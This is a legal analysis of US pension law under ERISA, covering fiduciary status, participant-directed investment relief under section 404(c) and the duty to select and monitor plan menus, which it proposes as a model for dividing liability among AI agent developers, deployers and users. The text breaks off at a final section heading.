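# Fiduciary Duty When the User Chooses: US Pension Law as a Model for the Liability of AI Developers

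## Who is responsible for a workplace pension, and why compare it with AI?

The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) is the US federal law that governs private workplace benefit plans and determines who is responsible for losses in a worker's retirement account. In a typical 401(k) plan, the worker chooses how to invest the account, but from a list of funds that a committee at the employer, or a firm the employer hired, has drawn up.

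People who use AI agents are in a comparable position. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out multi-step tasks for a user with tools such as a browser or a payment account. The user tells the agent what to do, but a company has already decided what it can do, how it handles vague instructions and which requests it refuses. If the agent books the wrong flight or buys from a fraudulent shop, the user has again chosen among options that someone else built. For retirement accounts, US law has a detailed answer to who is responsible, backed by fifty years of lawsuits.

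### What a fiduciary is

A fiduciary is a person legally bound to use power over someone else's affairs in that person's interest. The model is the trustee, who holds property for a beneficiary and may sell it, lease it or borrow against it. The beneficiary lives with the results of these decisions but does not make them and often cannot see them. An ordinary contract gives the beneficiary poor protection because the two sides cannot write down in advance what the trustee should do in every situation. The trustee therefore needs discretion, and the law imposes a general duty to use it in the beneficiary's interest.

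That obligation is strict. In *Pegram et al. v. Herdrich* (2000), the U.S. Supreme Court traced ERISA's fiduciary duties to the common law of trusts, which bars trustees from taking a position in which they would benefit from betraying the beneficiary. The Court quoted Benjamin Cardozo's statement in a 1928 New York case that a trustee is held to "something stricter than the morals of the market place". A car dealer may push the model with the best margin, but a trustee who chose how to spend trust money that way would breach their duty.

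### From a promised income to an individual account

Employer pensions became common in the American private sector in the decade or so after the Second World War, and the most common type was the defined benefit plan (Langbein, 2023, *ERISA's Role in the Demise of Defined Benefit Pension Plans*). Such a plan promises a monthly income for life under a formula that usually depends on pay and years of service. For example, a hypothetical plan that pays 1.5 percent of final salary for each year worked would give someone who retires after thirty years with a final salary of $60,000 a pension of $27,000 a year, however the stock market had performed. Defined contribution plans, which are savings accounts that often have tax advantages, also existed, mostly as a second plan for highly paid staff.

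In a defined benefit plan, the employer bears nearly all of the investment risk, covering shortfalls and benefiting from surpluses. By 1986, the plan at issue in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Hughes Aircraft Co. et al. v. Jacobson et al* (1999) held almost $1 billion more than the value of the benefits its members had earned, and part of the money had come from employees' compulsory contributions. Hughes stopped contributing but still required employees to contribute. When retired members claimed an interest in the surplus, the Court unanimously rejected the claim. It reasoned that because the employer would have had to cover a shortfall, members had a right only to the promised pension.

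In a defined contribution plan, the worker gets whatever the account holds. If a $400,000 account loses a quarter of its value, nobody owes the worker the missing $100,000 unless somebody broke a duty. Who had which duty therefore matters far more to the worker than it did under the older arrangement.

Most savers are now in this position. Defined benefit plans had more active participants than defined contribution plans until 1984, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). By 2021, defined benefit plans had about 12 million and defined contribution plans about 88 million, according to Labor Department data charted by the Economic Policy Institute. The department changed how it counted defined contribution participants in 2005, which probably explains some of that year's jump from 52 to 62 million, but the trend is clear. The U.S. Department of Labor's *How have the number of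 private pension plans grown by type* (2025) puts defined benefit plans at a third of all plans that filed reports in 1975 and about 7 percent by 2000. Defined benefit plans were already outnumbered in the 1970s but still had more participants because they were, on average, much larger.

Congress wrote ERISA mainly with the older kind of plan in mind. Its findings, in the U.S. Code's *General Provisions* (2023), describe employees who lost expected pensions after long service because their plans had no vesting rules (a vested benefit is one the worker keeps after leaving), and plans that closed before they had enough money to pay. Congress responded with vesting rules, minimum funding requirements and insurance against plan termination. These measures protect a promised pension, but they do much less for a worker who has only an individual account. Congress also found that employees lacked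 information and safeguards, so it required disclosure and set standards of conduct for fiduciaries. These rules do carry over to individual accounts, though less easily. The Pension Rights Center, an advocacy group, notes in *ERISA Class Action Suits Shape U.S. Retirement Future* that plans in which workers direct their own investments were not mainstream in 1974, and it credits litigators more than lawmakers with shaping what came after.

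*LaRue v. DeWolff, Boberg & Associates* (2008) shows the difficulty of applying ERISA to individual accounts. LaRue alleged that his employer had failed to carry out his investment instructions, costing his account about $150,000. ERISA makes a fiduciary repay losses "to the plan", and according to the Supreme Court's opinion, the appeals court had concluded that this provision offered remedies only for entire plans. That reading suits a common pool, where one bad investment does not change what any single member is due, but it makes little sense where a mistake can empty one account and leave the rest untouched. The Supreme Court let LaRue's claim for his own account go ahead. Justice Stevens wrote for the majority that the "landscape" of benefit plans had changed, as quoted in the law firm Goodwin's summary, *U.S. Supreme Court Allows 401(k) Plan Participant to Sue Plan Employer* (2008).

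### Who counts as a fiduciary, and what they owe

Fiduciary status under ERISA does not depend on job titles. Section 3(21), in the U.S. Code's *Definitions*, makes a person a fiduciary "to the extent" that he or she

- exercises discretionary authority or control over the management of the plan, or any authority or control over the management or disposition of its assets;
- gives investment advice on the plan's money for a fee or other compensation, or has the authority or responsibility to do so; or
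- has discretionary authority or responsibility in the administration of the plan.

The words "to the extent" mean that people are fiduciaries only for the parts of their work that meet the definition. A clerk who works out benefits under fixed rules has no discretion and is not a fiduciary. Managers who meet as a committee four times a year to review the funds are fiduciaries for that work, even if nobody told them so. The clause on assets omits the word "discretionary", so any control over the plan's assets is enough to make someone a fiduciary.

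A person can also be a fiduciary for only some of a plan's assets. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, that person is not a fiduciary for assets that he or she neither controls nor advises on, but can still be liable for a fellow fiduciary's breach. Some people become fiduciaries by appointment. Under the U.S. Code's *Establishment of trust*, a plan's assets must be held by trustees, who are either named in the documents or appointed by a named fiduciary. A mutual fund company does not become a fiduciary merely because a plan buys its shares. This exclusion will matter for the comparison with AI, because it puts the firm that makes a product on the list in a different legal position from the person who put the product there.

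Section 404(a) of ERISA, also part of the U.S. Code, sets out a fiduciary's duties. The Congressional Research Service, in *Tittle v. Enron Corp. and Fiduciary Duties Under ERISA*, identifies four standards of conduct in that section.

Loyalty means acting solely in the interest of participants and their beneficiaries, for the exclusive purpose of providing benefits and paying the plan's reasonable expenses. Prudence means using the care and skill of a prudent person "acting in a like capacity and familiar with such matters". Traditional trust law used the standard of a prudent person investing their own property. ERISA compares the fiduciary with someone who knows the business, so an honest amateur can fall short. The test is what such a person would have done under the circumstances at the time, so a fund's collapse after a careful review does not necessarily mean a breach, and choosing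 a fund without any review is careless even if the fund does well.

The duty to diversify requires a fiduciary to spread investments to minimize the risk of large losses, unless it is clearly prudent not to. Congress made an exception for certain individual account plans, which may hold the employer's own shares without breaching this duty. Finally, a fiduciary must follow the plan's documents only so far as they are consistent with ERISA, so a fiduciary cannot always defend a decision by showing that the plan required it.

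A fiduciary who breaches any of these duties must personally repay the plan's losses and return any profit they made from its assets. A court may also remove them from the role.

### The employer's two roles

The employer that sets up a plan is its sponsor, and it often runs the plan too, through its own staff. A traditional trustee would hardly be allowed such a conflict of interest. ERISA deals with it by dividing the employer's acts into two groups.

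The leading case is *Lockheed Corp. et al. v. Spink* (1996). Lockheed rehired Spink in 1979, when he was 61, and excluded him from its pension plan because of his age, as the law then allowed. After Congress banned such exclusions, Lockheed admitted him without credit for his years before 1988. It then amended the plan to offer larger pensions to workers who would retire early and give up any employment claims against the company. Spink refused, retired without the extra money and sued. The U.S. Supreme Court held that Lockheed and its directors were not acting as fiduciaries when they amended the plan. An employer that adopts, changes or ends a plan acts like the settlor of a trust, who creates the trust and sets its terms, and fiduciary duties do not apply to that function.

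Lockheed stood to gain from the waivers. In *Hughes*, the U.S. Supreme Court extended the rule to a plan that held workers' own contributions. The Court accepted that a sponsor may legitimately design a plan to keep staff, avoid strikes or make lawsuits less likely. It did not decide whether the rule would also cover a sham amendment that disguised an unlawful transfer of assets.

*Pegram*, a medical case, concerned the other side of the line. ERISA covers workplace health plans as well as pensions. Cynthia Herdrich had an inflamed mass in her abdomen. Her physician, Lori Pegram, decided she should wait eight days for an ultrasound at a facility more than fifty miles away that belonged to the physicians' own organization. Herdrich's appendix ruptured before the ultrasound. The organization took a fixed fee for each patient and paid its physician-owners a share of what was left at the end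 of the year, so they earned more when they provided less care. Herdrich won $35,000 for malpractice under state law. She also argued that the payment scheme itself breached a fiduciary duty under ERISA.

The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It held that a fiduciary under ERISA may have interests opposed to those of the beneficiaries, but must "wear only one" hat at a time, and must wear the fiduciary hat when making fiduciary decisions. A court must therefore ask first whether the person was performing a fiduciary function when taking the disputed action. Harm to the beneficiary does not settle that question. The Court did not believe Congress had meant to treat physicians' decisions that mix treatment with coverage as fiduciary decisions, partly because the opposite ruling would have ended for-profit organizations of this kind. The result can seem unsatisfying, because Pegram's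 organization had a financial interest in delay and Herdrich's only remedy for the delay was an ordinary malpractice claim.

The freedom to design a plan has a limit, though. Someone who runs a badly designed plan can be in breach even when its designer is not. In a footnote, the Court gave the example of a plan that pays administrators a bonus for turning down every tenth claimant. An employer might lawfully write such a plan, but an administrator who took the bonus would have trouble showing undivided attention to the claimants' interests.

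Lawyers still disagree about why settlor acts should be exempt. Muir and Stein, two law professors who trace the history of the doctrine in the *North Carolina Law Review*, find that the Labor Department and the Supreme Court adopted it for different reasons. The department reasoned that employers volunteer to offer plans and may fairly consider their own interests in designing them. The Court relied on a narrow reading of the wording of section 3(21). Anyone who wants to copy the rule into another field might be able to use the department's argument, but not the Court's, which depends on the wording of one statute.

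Writers on pensions often blur the roles of plan sponsor and fiduciary. Pyle's *Compliance Under ERISA Section 404(c) with Increasing Investment Alternatives and Account Accessibility*, for example, treats the sponsor as one of the fiduciaries. Strictly, deciding to offer a 401(k) plan is a settlor function and choosing its funds is a fiduciary one, even if the same people do both. "Sponsor liability" is shorthand for the liability of whoever acts as plan fiduciary, which may be the employer, a committee of its staff or an outside firm.

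### Developers, deployers and users

An AI service also involves several parties. The developer trains the model on which an agent runs, the deployer turns the model into a service, and the user gives the agent instructions. One company may be both developer and deployer, as OpenAI is when it sells its own agents, while a travel firm that builds a booking assistant on another company's model is only a deployer. Calling a company a "developer", like calling it an "employer", does not establish what it was doing when something went wrong, which is the first thing a court would ask under ERISA.

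When a participant controls the investments in an account, section 404(c) of ERISA frees the fiduciaries from liability for losses that result from that control, but they remain responsible for the list of funds. The law could divide responsibility for AI agents in the same way, with users bearing the results of their own instructions and developers responsible for what they make available to users. A Stanford policy brief of August 2026 already proposes ERISA as a model for a duty on agent developers, but it uses the functional test of section 3(21). Extending the model to participant choice is largely new here. One difficulty is that a user who gives an agent a bad instruction may harm a stranger, whereas a worker who picks a bad fund loses his or her own savings.

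## What responsibility passes to a worker who chooses the investments?

Strictly, a worker who chooses investments takes on no legal duty, but under section 404(c) of ERISA the worker loses someone they could otherwise sue. The section covers pension plans that have individual accounts and let participants control what is in them. Under the U.S. Code (2011), a participant who uses that control does not become a fiduciary by doing so, and no fiduciary is liable "for any loss, or by reason of any breach, which results from" the participant's control.

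Without the rule on status, a worker who moves money between funds would be a fiduciary under the functional test of section 3(21), because they control plan assets. They would owe a duty of prudence over their own savings, and the trustee who carried out their instructions might be liable for their mistakes as a fellow fiduciary.

Congress meant the relief to cover even reckless choices. The conference report on the 1974 bill, which the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas quoted in *In Re Enron Corp. Securities, Derivative & ERISA* (2003), gives the example of a participant who tells the trustee to put the whole account into one company's stock. The trustee is not liable for failing to diversify, or for buying something a prudent investor would avoid, unless the plan prohibits the purchase. The practical reason, according to Pyle, is that few employers would let workers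 choose their investments if employers had to cover the losses.

The statute's relief from liability does not apply during a blackout period, when participants cannot move their money and so are no longer choosing to keep their investments. Blackouts often happen because a plan is changing record keepers. Another clause restores the relief for fiduciaries who met ERISA's requirements in imposing the blackout.

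### A real opportunity to choose

The statute lets the Labor Department define control. The department issued its regulation in 1992 and amended it in 2010, and it appears in the Code of Federal Regulations as *ERISA section 404(c) plans*. The regulation sets conditions for the plan as a whole and a further test for each transaction.

Participants must have a reasonable opportunity to give instructions to an identified fiduciary who has to follow them, and they must be able to get written confirmation. A plan may limit how often they can give instructions, but for at least three of its core funds it must accept them at least once in any three-month period, and more often for investments volatile enough to require it. The department reads the three-month rule literally. In its examples, a plan that takes instructions only on January 1, April 4, July 1 and October 1 fails because a worker could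 give none from January 2 through April 1, while one that takes them during the first ten days of each quarter passes.

The plan must also offer a "broad range" of investments. Participants need at least three alternatives, each diversified and each with materially different risk and return. Together, these must let participants build a portfolio at any level of risk that would normally suit them, and each must tend to reduce overall risk when combined with the others. Three good funds that all hold shares in large American companies would not qualify. A plan may also offer the employer's own stock, but relief from liability for those purchases requires further safeguards, including public trading of the stock, confidential handling of participants' trades and the same information other shareholders get.

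A fiduciary gets no relief for carrying out certain instructions, such as those that conflict with valid plan documents, endanger the plan's tax status or could lose more than the account holds. The last exclusion matters for the comparison with AI because it limits the relief to losses that the worker's own account can cover.

### Control that is independent in fact

A plan can meet all of these conditions and still lose relief for a particular transaction, because the participant must have exercised control that was "independent in fact". This depends on the circumstances, but the Code of Federal Regulations lists three situations in which control is not independent:

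- a plan fiduciary or the sponsor put improper influence on the participant;
- a plan fiduciary concealed material non-public facts about the investment, unless disclosing them would have broken the law;
- the participant was legally incompetent, and the fiduciary knew it and accepted the instructions anyway.

If the participant buys property from a fiduciary, or sells property to one, the choice counts as independent only if the price is fair.

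The rule on concealment is the hardest to apply, because the people who run a plan often also run the company. Employees of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001 amid accounting scandals, argued that the plan's fiduciaries had hidden the company's true condition, so the employees had never really controlled their purchases of its stock. The defendants replied that telling plan members alone would have broken securities law. The Department of Labor argued in its *Enron Amicus Brief, Part 1* (2002), an outside submission to the court, that the fiduciaries could at least have stopped buying the stock, which no securities law prevented. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas adopted the department's position and rejected the defense.

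A court hearing a similar claim about Motorola stock reached the opposite result, as the law firm Proskauer reports in its *Editor's Overview*. The alleged misstatements had appeared in the company's filings with the securities regulator. Nobody had made them while acting as a plan fiduciary, so the fiduciaries had no duty to correct them and kept their relief from liability. Because the employer has two roles, a worker can rely on bad information from it and still count as having chosen independently, if the employer gave that information as a company and not as a fiduciary.

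Fiduciaries do not have to give participants investment advice. A committee that sees a worker making an obvious mistake may stay silent without losing its relief from liability. If it does speak, it may not materially mislead participants. Pyle cites the appeals court's decision in the *Unisys* litigation for this rule.

Finally, under the regulation, the loss must be the "direct and necessary result" of the participant's choice, which is narrower than the statute's "results from". If a participant tells a fiduciary to buy a certain stock, and the fiduciary buys it from a firm with which ERISA forbids the plan to deal, the fiduciary is liable for the unlawful purchase because the fiduciary, not the participant, chose the seller.

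### What the plan must tell participants

A plan's fiduciaries get relief under section 404(c) only if participants are told that the plan is meant to be a section 404(c) plan and that the fiduciaries may therefore not be liable for losses from participants' instructions. Until 2010, the Labor Department's disclosure conditions for participant choice applied only to plans whose employers wanted this relief. When the department changed the rules that year, it explained that compliance had been voluntary and that the conditions had not covered workers in other plans that let them choose investments.

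Since then, a separate rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Fiduciary requirements for disclosure in participant-directed individual account plans*, has applied whether or not the employer seeks relief. It treats disclosure as part of a fiduciary's ordinary duties of prudence and loyalty. Before participants first invest, and at least once a year after that, the plan's administrator must explain how to give instructions, list the investments on the menu and disclose the fees.

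Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the administrator must present the main facts about each investment in a chart that makes comparison easy. For a fund without a fixed return, the chart shows average annual returns over one, five and ten years beside those of a broad market index. It gives annual costs as a percentage and as dollars per $1,000 invested, so a 0.75 percent charge must also appear as $7.50. Every quarter, participants get a statement of the dollar amounts that the plan took from their accounts for administration and individual services. An administrator who relies reasonably and in good faith on figures from a fund company is not liable if those figures are wrong.

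These duties are to deliver information, and no one has to check that workers understood it. Fred Reish, a benefits lawyer, told a Labor Department advisory council before the 2010 changes that most participants lacked the knowledge to build a suitable portfolio, and he wanted investment education to be a condition of relief. Reish and Bennett, in *Fred Reish Testifies Before the DOL Advisory Council*, cite a survey in which more than 60 percent of investors found fund prospectuses very or somewhat hard to understand. The comparison chart is a better document than a prospectus, but the department did not adopt the education requirement. A worker who throws the chart away still counts as having had the opportunity to make an informed choice.

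### When the worker does not choose

Many workers never say how to invest their money, and this once discouraged employers from enrolling them automatically. An employer that invested a worker's money without instructions was making the decision itself and could be liable for it. According to the International Foundation of Employee Benefit Plans (IFEBP), employers commonly waited for workers to sign up, and about a third of eligible workers did not take part.

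Congress responded in the Pension Protection Act of 2006 with section 404(c)(5), which treats a worker who makes no choice as having exercised control if the plan puts the money into a "qualified default investment alternative". The Labor Department limits these mainly to diversified mixes of stocks and bonds. A common one is the target-date fund, which shifts toward bonds as the worker's expected retirement year approaches.

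Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), the worker must have had the chance to direct the money and not used it. The worker must also have received a notice, generally at least 30 days before becoming eligible or before the first default investment. The Department of Labor's *Default Investment Alternatives Under Participant Directed Individual Account Plans* (2007) requires the notice to explain when the plan will use the default, what the investment aims to do and how participants can move their money out. The notice must also describe the fees, as the department's *Field Assistance Bulletin No. 2008-03* (2008) confirms. Fiduciaries remain responsible for choosing the default prudently and for monitoring it.

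"Control" is a legal fiction when the worker has made no choice, so the worker's protection comes from limits on where the money can go. A worker who does choose may put everything into one volatile fund, but an employer that did the same for a worker who hadn't chosen could not use the default rule. The three regulations, on choice, disclosure and defaults, were still in the Code of Federal Regulations in August 2026.

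### A worker near retirement

A hypothetical worker of 63 has $500,000 in a 401(k) plan that meets every condition. The menu includes a fund of small-company stocks, which the committee selected after a careful review and continues to monitor. The worker moves the whole account into it. Small-company stocks then have a very bad year, and the fund falls 40 percent, leaving $300,000 in the account.

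The worker has no claim for the $200,000. The committee offered a sound fund alongside safer ones, and the worker decided how much to put in it. Putting half the money in a bond fund that held its value would have cut the loss to $100,000, but the committee had no duty to point this out. Michael Kreps, a benefits lawyer, gave the trade magazine PLANSPONSOR almost the same example in *Breaking Down ERISA Section 404(c) to the Basics*: an 80-year-old who invests everything in small companies. Without section 404(c), he said, the employer would have to ask, "is that my fault or theirs?"

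The regulation gives a similar example, in which a participant puts everything into a stock fund that a bank manages as a plan fiduciary. Stocks fall while bonds hold steady, and the bank is not liable merely because the account held no bonds. If the bank instead fills the fund with a few highly speculative stocks, it is liable, because the participant chose a diversified stock fund and the bank's imprudence did not necessarily follow from that choice. The 63-year-old could also have a claim if a committee member had urged the move while hiding damaging facts about the fund.

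### When a plan misses the conditions

The effect of failing a condition of section 404(c) is less clear. Workers in Enron's savings plan could put their own contributions into company stock or other investments, while Enron made its matching contributions mainly in stock. When the workers sued, the defendants relied on section 404(c) against claims over the stock workers had chosen themselves. The Department of Labor argued that ERISA relieves fiduciaries of responsibility for participants' choices only if the plan qualifies under section 404(c). Otherwise, it said, they keep "full fiduciary responsibility for all of the plan's investments", including those that workers requested.

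The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas largely agreed. It held that a fiduciary claiming the relief must prove that it applies. If the plan does not qualify, the court wrote, the fiduciaries "retain liability for all investment decisions made, including decisions by the Plan participants". That sentence has long been quoted in warnings to employers, but the court never applied it to a finished case. It was ruling on motions to dismiss and left open whether Enron's plan had qualified.

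The point could matter to many employers. Reish testified that the "vast majority" of plans failed at least one of about 20 to 25 conditions, often because nobody had told participants that the plan intended to comply. He gave no count, and his firm sold compliance advice. Some of the conditions he criticized no longer apply, and Kreps told PLANSPONSOR that record keepers now automate much of the work. Still, it would be harsh to make an employer liable for the losses in every account because of one missing notice.

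The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit later read ERISA differently in *Jenkins v. Yager* (2006). Jenkins, a former employee of an auto-parts distributor, sued Michael Yager, who owned the company and was the trustee of its 401(k) plan, after the plan's accounts lost more than $700,000 in three years. The plan clearly did not meet the requirements of section 404(c), because for most of its existence participants could change their investments only once a year. In practice, they had to choose the next year's funds before they knew how the current year's had done. Jenkins argued that the arrangement was itself illegal, because ERISA gives trustees exclusive authority over plan assets and Yager had given part of that authority to the workers.

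The court found an "implied exception" that allows participant choice even in plans that fail the conditions. It quoted the Labor Department's 1992 statement that "noncomplying plans do not necessarily violate ERISA". Because Yager had lost his automatic protection, the court examined his conduct under the ordinary duty of prudence, and he won on the 401(k) money. He had picked four funds with good long-term records, discussed them with an adviser about once a week and arranged yearly meetings for the staff. He also testified that he had never reviewed individual participants' investment choices, which would be hard to excuse if he had been responsible for those choices as if they were his own.

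The Seventh Circuit's approach fits the statute better. ERISA makes fiduciaries pay for losses that result from a breach, and failing to qualify for a defense is not in itself a breach. But fiduciaries who argue instead that they acted prudently can lose. According to the Illinois State Bar Association's summary of *Peabody v. Davis*, section 404(c) did not apply to a participant whose account was 98 percent in company stock. The court found the fiduciaries imprudent because they were in a position to know that the company's business model was in serious trouble.

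Fiduciaries can also argue that their breach did not cause the loss. When the Enron court ruled in 2003, appeals courts disagreed about who had to prove causation. The Second and Sixth Circuits required the worker to show that the breach caused the loss. The Fifth and Eighth required the fiduciary to prove that something else caused it, once the worker had shown a breach and a related loss.

For the 63-year-old, the outcome might therefore depend on which condition the plan had missed. If the committee's only failure was not announcing that the plan was meant to qualify under section 404(c), it could argue that the worker would have bought the same fund anyway. It would have a weaker defense if the plan let workers change their investments only once a year. If the worker had tried to sell after the first 10 percent drop, with $450,000 left, and had to wait while the account fell to $300,000,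 the restriction would have cost them $150,000. The worker would still have to persuade a court that imposing the restriction was imprudent.

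## What responsibility stays with those who choose the menu?

The fiduciaries who draw up a 401(k) menu must choose each investment prudently, keep reviewing it, and remove it if it stops being prudent. Giving workers a choice does not end those duties, but courts disagreed for years about whether a worker's choice could excuse fiduciaries from paying for a breach.

The 63-year-old who lost $200,000 in a fund of small-company stocks had no claim because the committee had reviewed the fund carefully. Suppose instead that the committee had never reviewed the fund, and that any competent review would have kept it off the menu. The worker would still have decided to put the whole account there. Section 404(c) covers a loss that "results from" the participant's control, but this loss depended on both the committee's decision to offer the fund and the worker's decision to buy it.

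### One loss with two causes

Early appeals court decisions favored the fiduciaries. In *In re Unisys* (1996), workers sued over 401(k) money invested in contracts with an insurance company that had guaranteed a return and then gone into receivership. They argued that the fiduciaries had been imprudent, had failed to diversify and had misled them about the risk. *Why Complying with ERISA Section 404(c)'s Safe Harbor Is Worth the Effort* (Davidson and Drury, 2010), which argues for the fiduciaries' side, sets out the court's reasoning. The Third Circuit relied on the statute's words "any loss" to hold that fiduciaries who have breached a duty can still escape liability if they show a "causal nexus" between the participant's control and the loss.

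That depends on evidence, so the court sent the case back for trial to determine what information the workers had received and whether the plan's restrictions on moving money between funds had left them any real control. The trial judge found no breach, and added that section 404(c) would have protected the fiduciaries anyway, because the participants had stayed in the fund despite plentiful public information about the insurer's problems.

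In *Langbecker v. Electronic Data Systems* (2007), workers who held EDS stock in their 401(k) accounts said the fiduciaries should have stopped offering it. EDS, a computer services company, had issued a warning in 2002, and its share price fell from $36.46 to $17.20, according to LaVoy's *Langbecker v. Electronic Data Systems Corp*. The Fifth Circuit had to decide whether the workers could sue together as a class. As Davidson and Drury report, the majority reasoned that the losses required two separate acts, the fiduciaries putting bad stock on the menu and participants who had the required information buying it. A court would therefore have to look at what each participant did. Many had kept buying the stock after they knew the facts that supposedly made it a bad investment. The majority set aside the order that had allowed the class action.

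The vote was 2–1. *Important ERISA Class Action Decision* (Barnett, 2007) calls Judge Reavley's dissent strong, though Barnett was one of the workers' lawyers. The ruling matters beyond this case because few people will pay for a federal lawsuit over one account.

The majority also relied on the text of Section 404(c), which frees fiduciaries from liability "by reason of any breach" and so seems to assume that a breach has occurred. If fiduciaries lost this relief whenever they chose an investment badly, the majority said, it would apply only to those who had done nothing wrong and did not need it. The court also said that participants "are not helpless victims of every error".

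In *Hecker v. Deere & Co.* (2009), workers complained that Deere had accepted the "retail" fees that the public pays, when retirement plans as large as its own could have negotiated lower ones. The two plans offered 26 investments and a brokerage window, which let participants buy about 2,500 more funds that the fiduciaries had not selected. The Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal of the workers' suit. In passages quoted by the benefits consulting firm October Three, the court noted that annual fees ranged from 0.07 percent to just over 1 percent and that the funds competed for ordinary investors' money. It held that ERISA does not require fiduciaries to "scour the market" for the cheapest fund.

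The court also held that section 404(c) protected Deere. It declined to decide whether this protection always covers the selection of funds. It ruled for Deere because the company had met the section's conditions and offered a wide enough range of funds for participants to control their own risk of loss.

The court had a practical concern, since a committee can study thirty funds but hardly 2,500. But a wide range of fees does not help a worker who wants a particular fund and could have had it for less. The court's reasoning also seemed to give fiduciaries a reason to add funds, even bad ones, because a longer list meant more choice and therefore less liability.

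The Labor Department raised that problem when the workers asked for a rehearing. The Seventh Circuit refused the request in *Dennis Hecker v. Deere & Company* (2009), but agreed that the department was "right to criticize such a strategy", because the strategy would leave unsophisticated workers to screen investments that a responsible fiduciary should have excluded. The judges said that their decision did not approve it. The workers had never alleged that any of Deere's 26 investments was unsound, only that the plans paid retail prices. The docket in CertPool's *Dennis Hecker, et al. v. Deere & Company* shows that the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

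### Who controls the menu

The Labor Department had taken the opposite view since 1992, but in a footnote to the preamble of its regulation rather than in the regulation itself. The department wrote there that choosing the menu is a fiduciary function and "not a direct and necessary result of any participant direction". It later argued in court briefs that fiduciaries select a fund before any participant can buy it, so the selection cannot result from the purchase.

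The timing argument shows only that the participant did not cause the selection. The test in the statute is what caused the loss, and a loss can have both an earlier and a later cause. The department therefore needed a reason to hold the fiduciary responsible for the earlier cause even when the participant supplied the later one.

The Fourth Circuit accepted the department's conclusion in *DiFelice v. U.S. Airways, Inc.* (Motz, 2007), decided the same year as *Langbecker*. U.S. Airways had filed for bankruptcy in August 2002, and the cancellation of its parent company's stock left shareholders with nothing. Vincent DiFelice sued over the stock in the company's retirement plan. Judge Motz, writing for a unanimous panel, agreed with him about section 404(c) but ruled for the company.

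A better reason came in *Howell v. Motorola* (2011), in which workers objected to the company stock fund in Motorola's plan. Motorola had lent heavily to Telsim, a Turkish phone company that seemed unlikely to repay. The Department of Labor (2010) asked in its brief whether having other investments on the menu was enough for section 404(c) to protect fiduciaries who knew that one was imprudent.

The Seventh Circuit (2011) concluded that section 404(c) does not protect fiduciaries when they choose a fund for the menu or continue to offer it. The section's purpose, the court reasoned, is to relieve fiduciaries of responsibility for decisions they do not control, such as a participant's decision to put 40 percent of an account in one fund and 60 percent in another. Participants have no power over which funds appear on the menu, and the relief applies "only with respect to decisions that the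 participant can make".

Motorola's fiduciaries still won. The court called the evidence that the stock was imprudent "fatally thin". It consisted of one expert's unsupported assertion, some warning signs about Telsim and a falling share price. Motorola was fundamentally sound throughout, and participants could move their money on almost any day. The court also noted that the plan offered three other investments, and later eight, so nobody had to depend on Motorola stock. The other funds counted as evidence that the fiduciaries had been prudent, even though they could not make section 404(c) apply.

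A legal commentary on Mondaq (2011) objected that the court did not need to discuss section 404(c), because the fiduciaries would have won anyway. It also called the department's reading "devoid of support in the statutory text". That goes too far, because the statute refers to a participant's control "over the assets in his account", which fits dividing an account among funds much better than putting a fund on the list.

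*Howell*'s reading is more persuasive, and it still gives section 404(c) an effect, contrary to the *Langbecker* majority's objection. In Congress's own example from 1974, a participant orders the trustee to put everything into one company's stock. Following that order would otherwise be a breach, and section 404(c) excuses it without excusing the selection of a bad menu.

The court did not apply its principle consistently, though. The workers had also accused Motorola's directors of failing to supervise the committee that ran the plan, and the court held that section 404(c) protected them from this claim. Participants do not choose the committee any more than they choose the menu, so by the court's own logic section 404(c) should not have protected the directors. The ruling made little difference, since the court thought the claim "borders on frivolous."

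### The 2010 amendment after *Loper Bright*

In October 2010, the Labor Department moved its position from the footnote into the regulation. Under the amended text, section 404(c) relief does not free a fiduciary from the duty to prudently select and monitor the investments on the menu and the plan's service providers. The amendment took effect in December, a month before the *Howell* decision, which applied the older version.

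This cured one defect, since the *Langbecker* majority had dismissed the footnote as a comment on a regulation, and the Seventh Circuit had told the department in *Hecker* that it was free to issue a rule on the subject. Under *Chevron*, a 1984 Supreme Court decision, judges had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, so a proper regulation would have been hard to challenge. But the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, although they may still find an agency's long-held view persuasive.

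Under *Loper Bright*, Congress can still give an agency the power to define a term in a statute. Courts then check that the agency has stayed within that power and has reasoned properly. Section 404(c) contains such a grant for control, which a participant exercises "as determined under regulations of the Secretary" of Labor, but no similar words follow "results from". The 2010 amendment appears in the part of the regulation on the effects of control, not the part that defines it. A fiduciary could therefore argue that the department was making a rule about causation, which Congress had left to the courts. The department could reply that it was defining the limits of control, because participants do not control a list that someone else wrote.

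How much this matters probably depends on the court. The Seventh Circuit based *Howell* on the purpose and wording of the statute, so the loss of *Chevron* barely weakens it. The Ninth Circuit deferred to the department in 2013, in an early stage of *Tibble v. Edison International*, but the Supreme Court said in *Loper Bright* that older decisions based on *Chevron* remain binding. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, is the most promising place for a challenge. The *Langbecker* majority thought that the department's reading contradicted the statute, and would have rejected it whether or not deference applied. A judge there who agreed could find that the amendment repeats the same mistake in a more formal document.

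### The duty to keep looking

*Tibble* reached the Supreme Court in 2015 on a different question. The 401(k) plan of Edison International, a California power company, offered several mutual funds in their "retail" share class. A fund's share classes hold the same investments but charge different fees, and large institutions can often buy a class with lower fees. Workers sued in 2007 because Edison's plan was large enough to qualify for the cheaper class of these funds but had not used it.

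Edison had added three of the funds in 1999. ERISA generally gives people six years from a breach to sue, so the lower courts ruled that the claims over those three came too late. On that view, a fiduciary who chose a bad fund and wasn't sued within six years could leave it on the menu indefinitely, unless circumstances changed enough to require a new review.

The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Under trust law, from which ERISA's duties come, a trustee must review investments regularly and remove unsuitable ones, and this duty is separate from the duty to choose well at the start. Workers could therefore sue over a failure in the past six years to review a fund, even if the fund had joined the menu earlier. The Court did not say how often or how thoroughly a committee must review its funds. It sent the case back for the lower courts to consider what the duty required of Edison.

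### Good funds do not excuse bad ones

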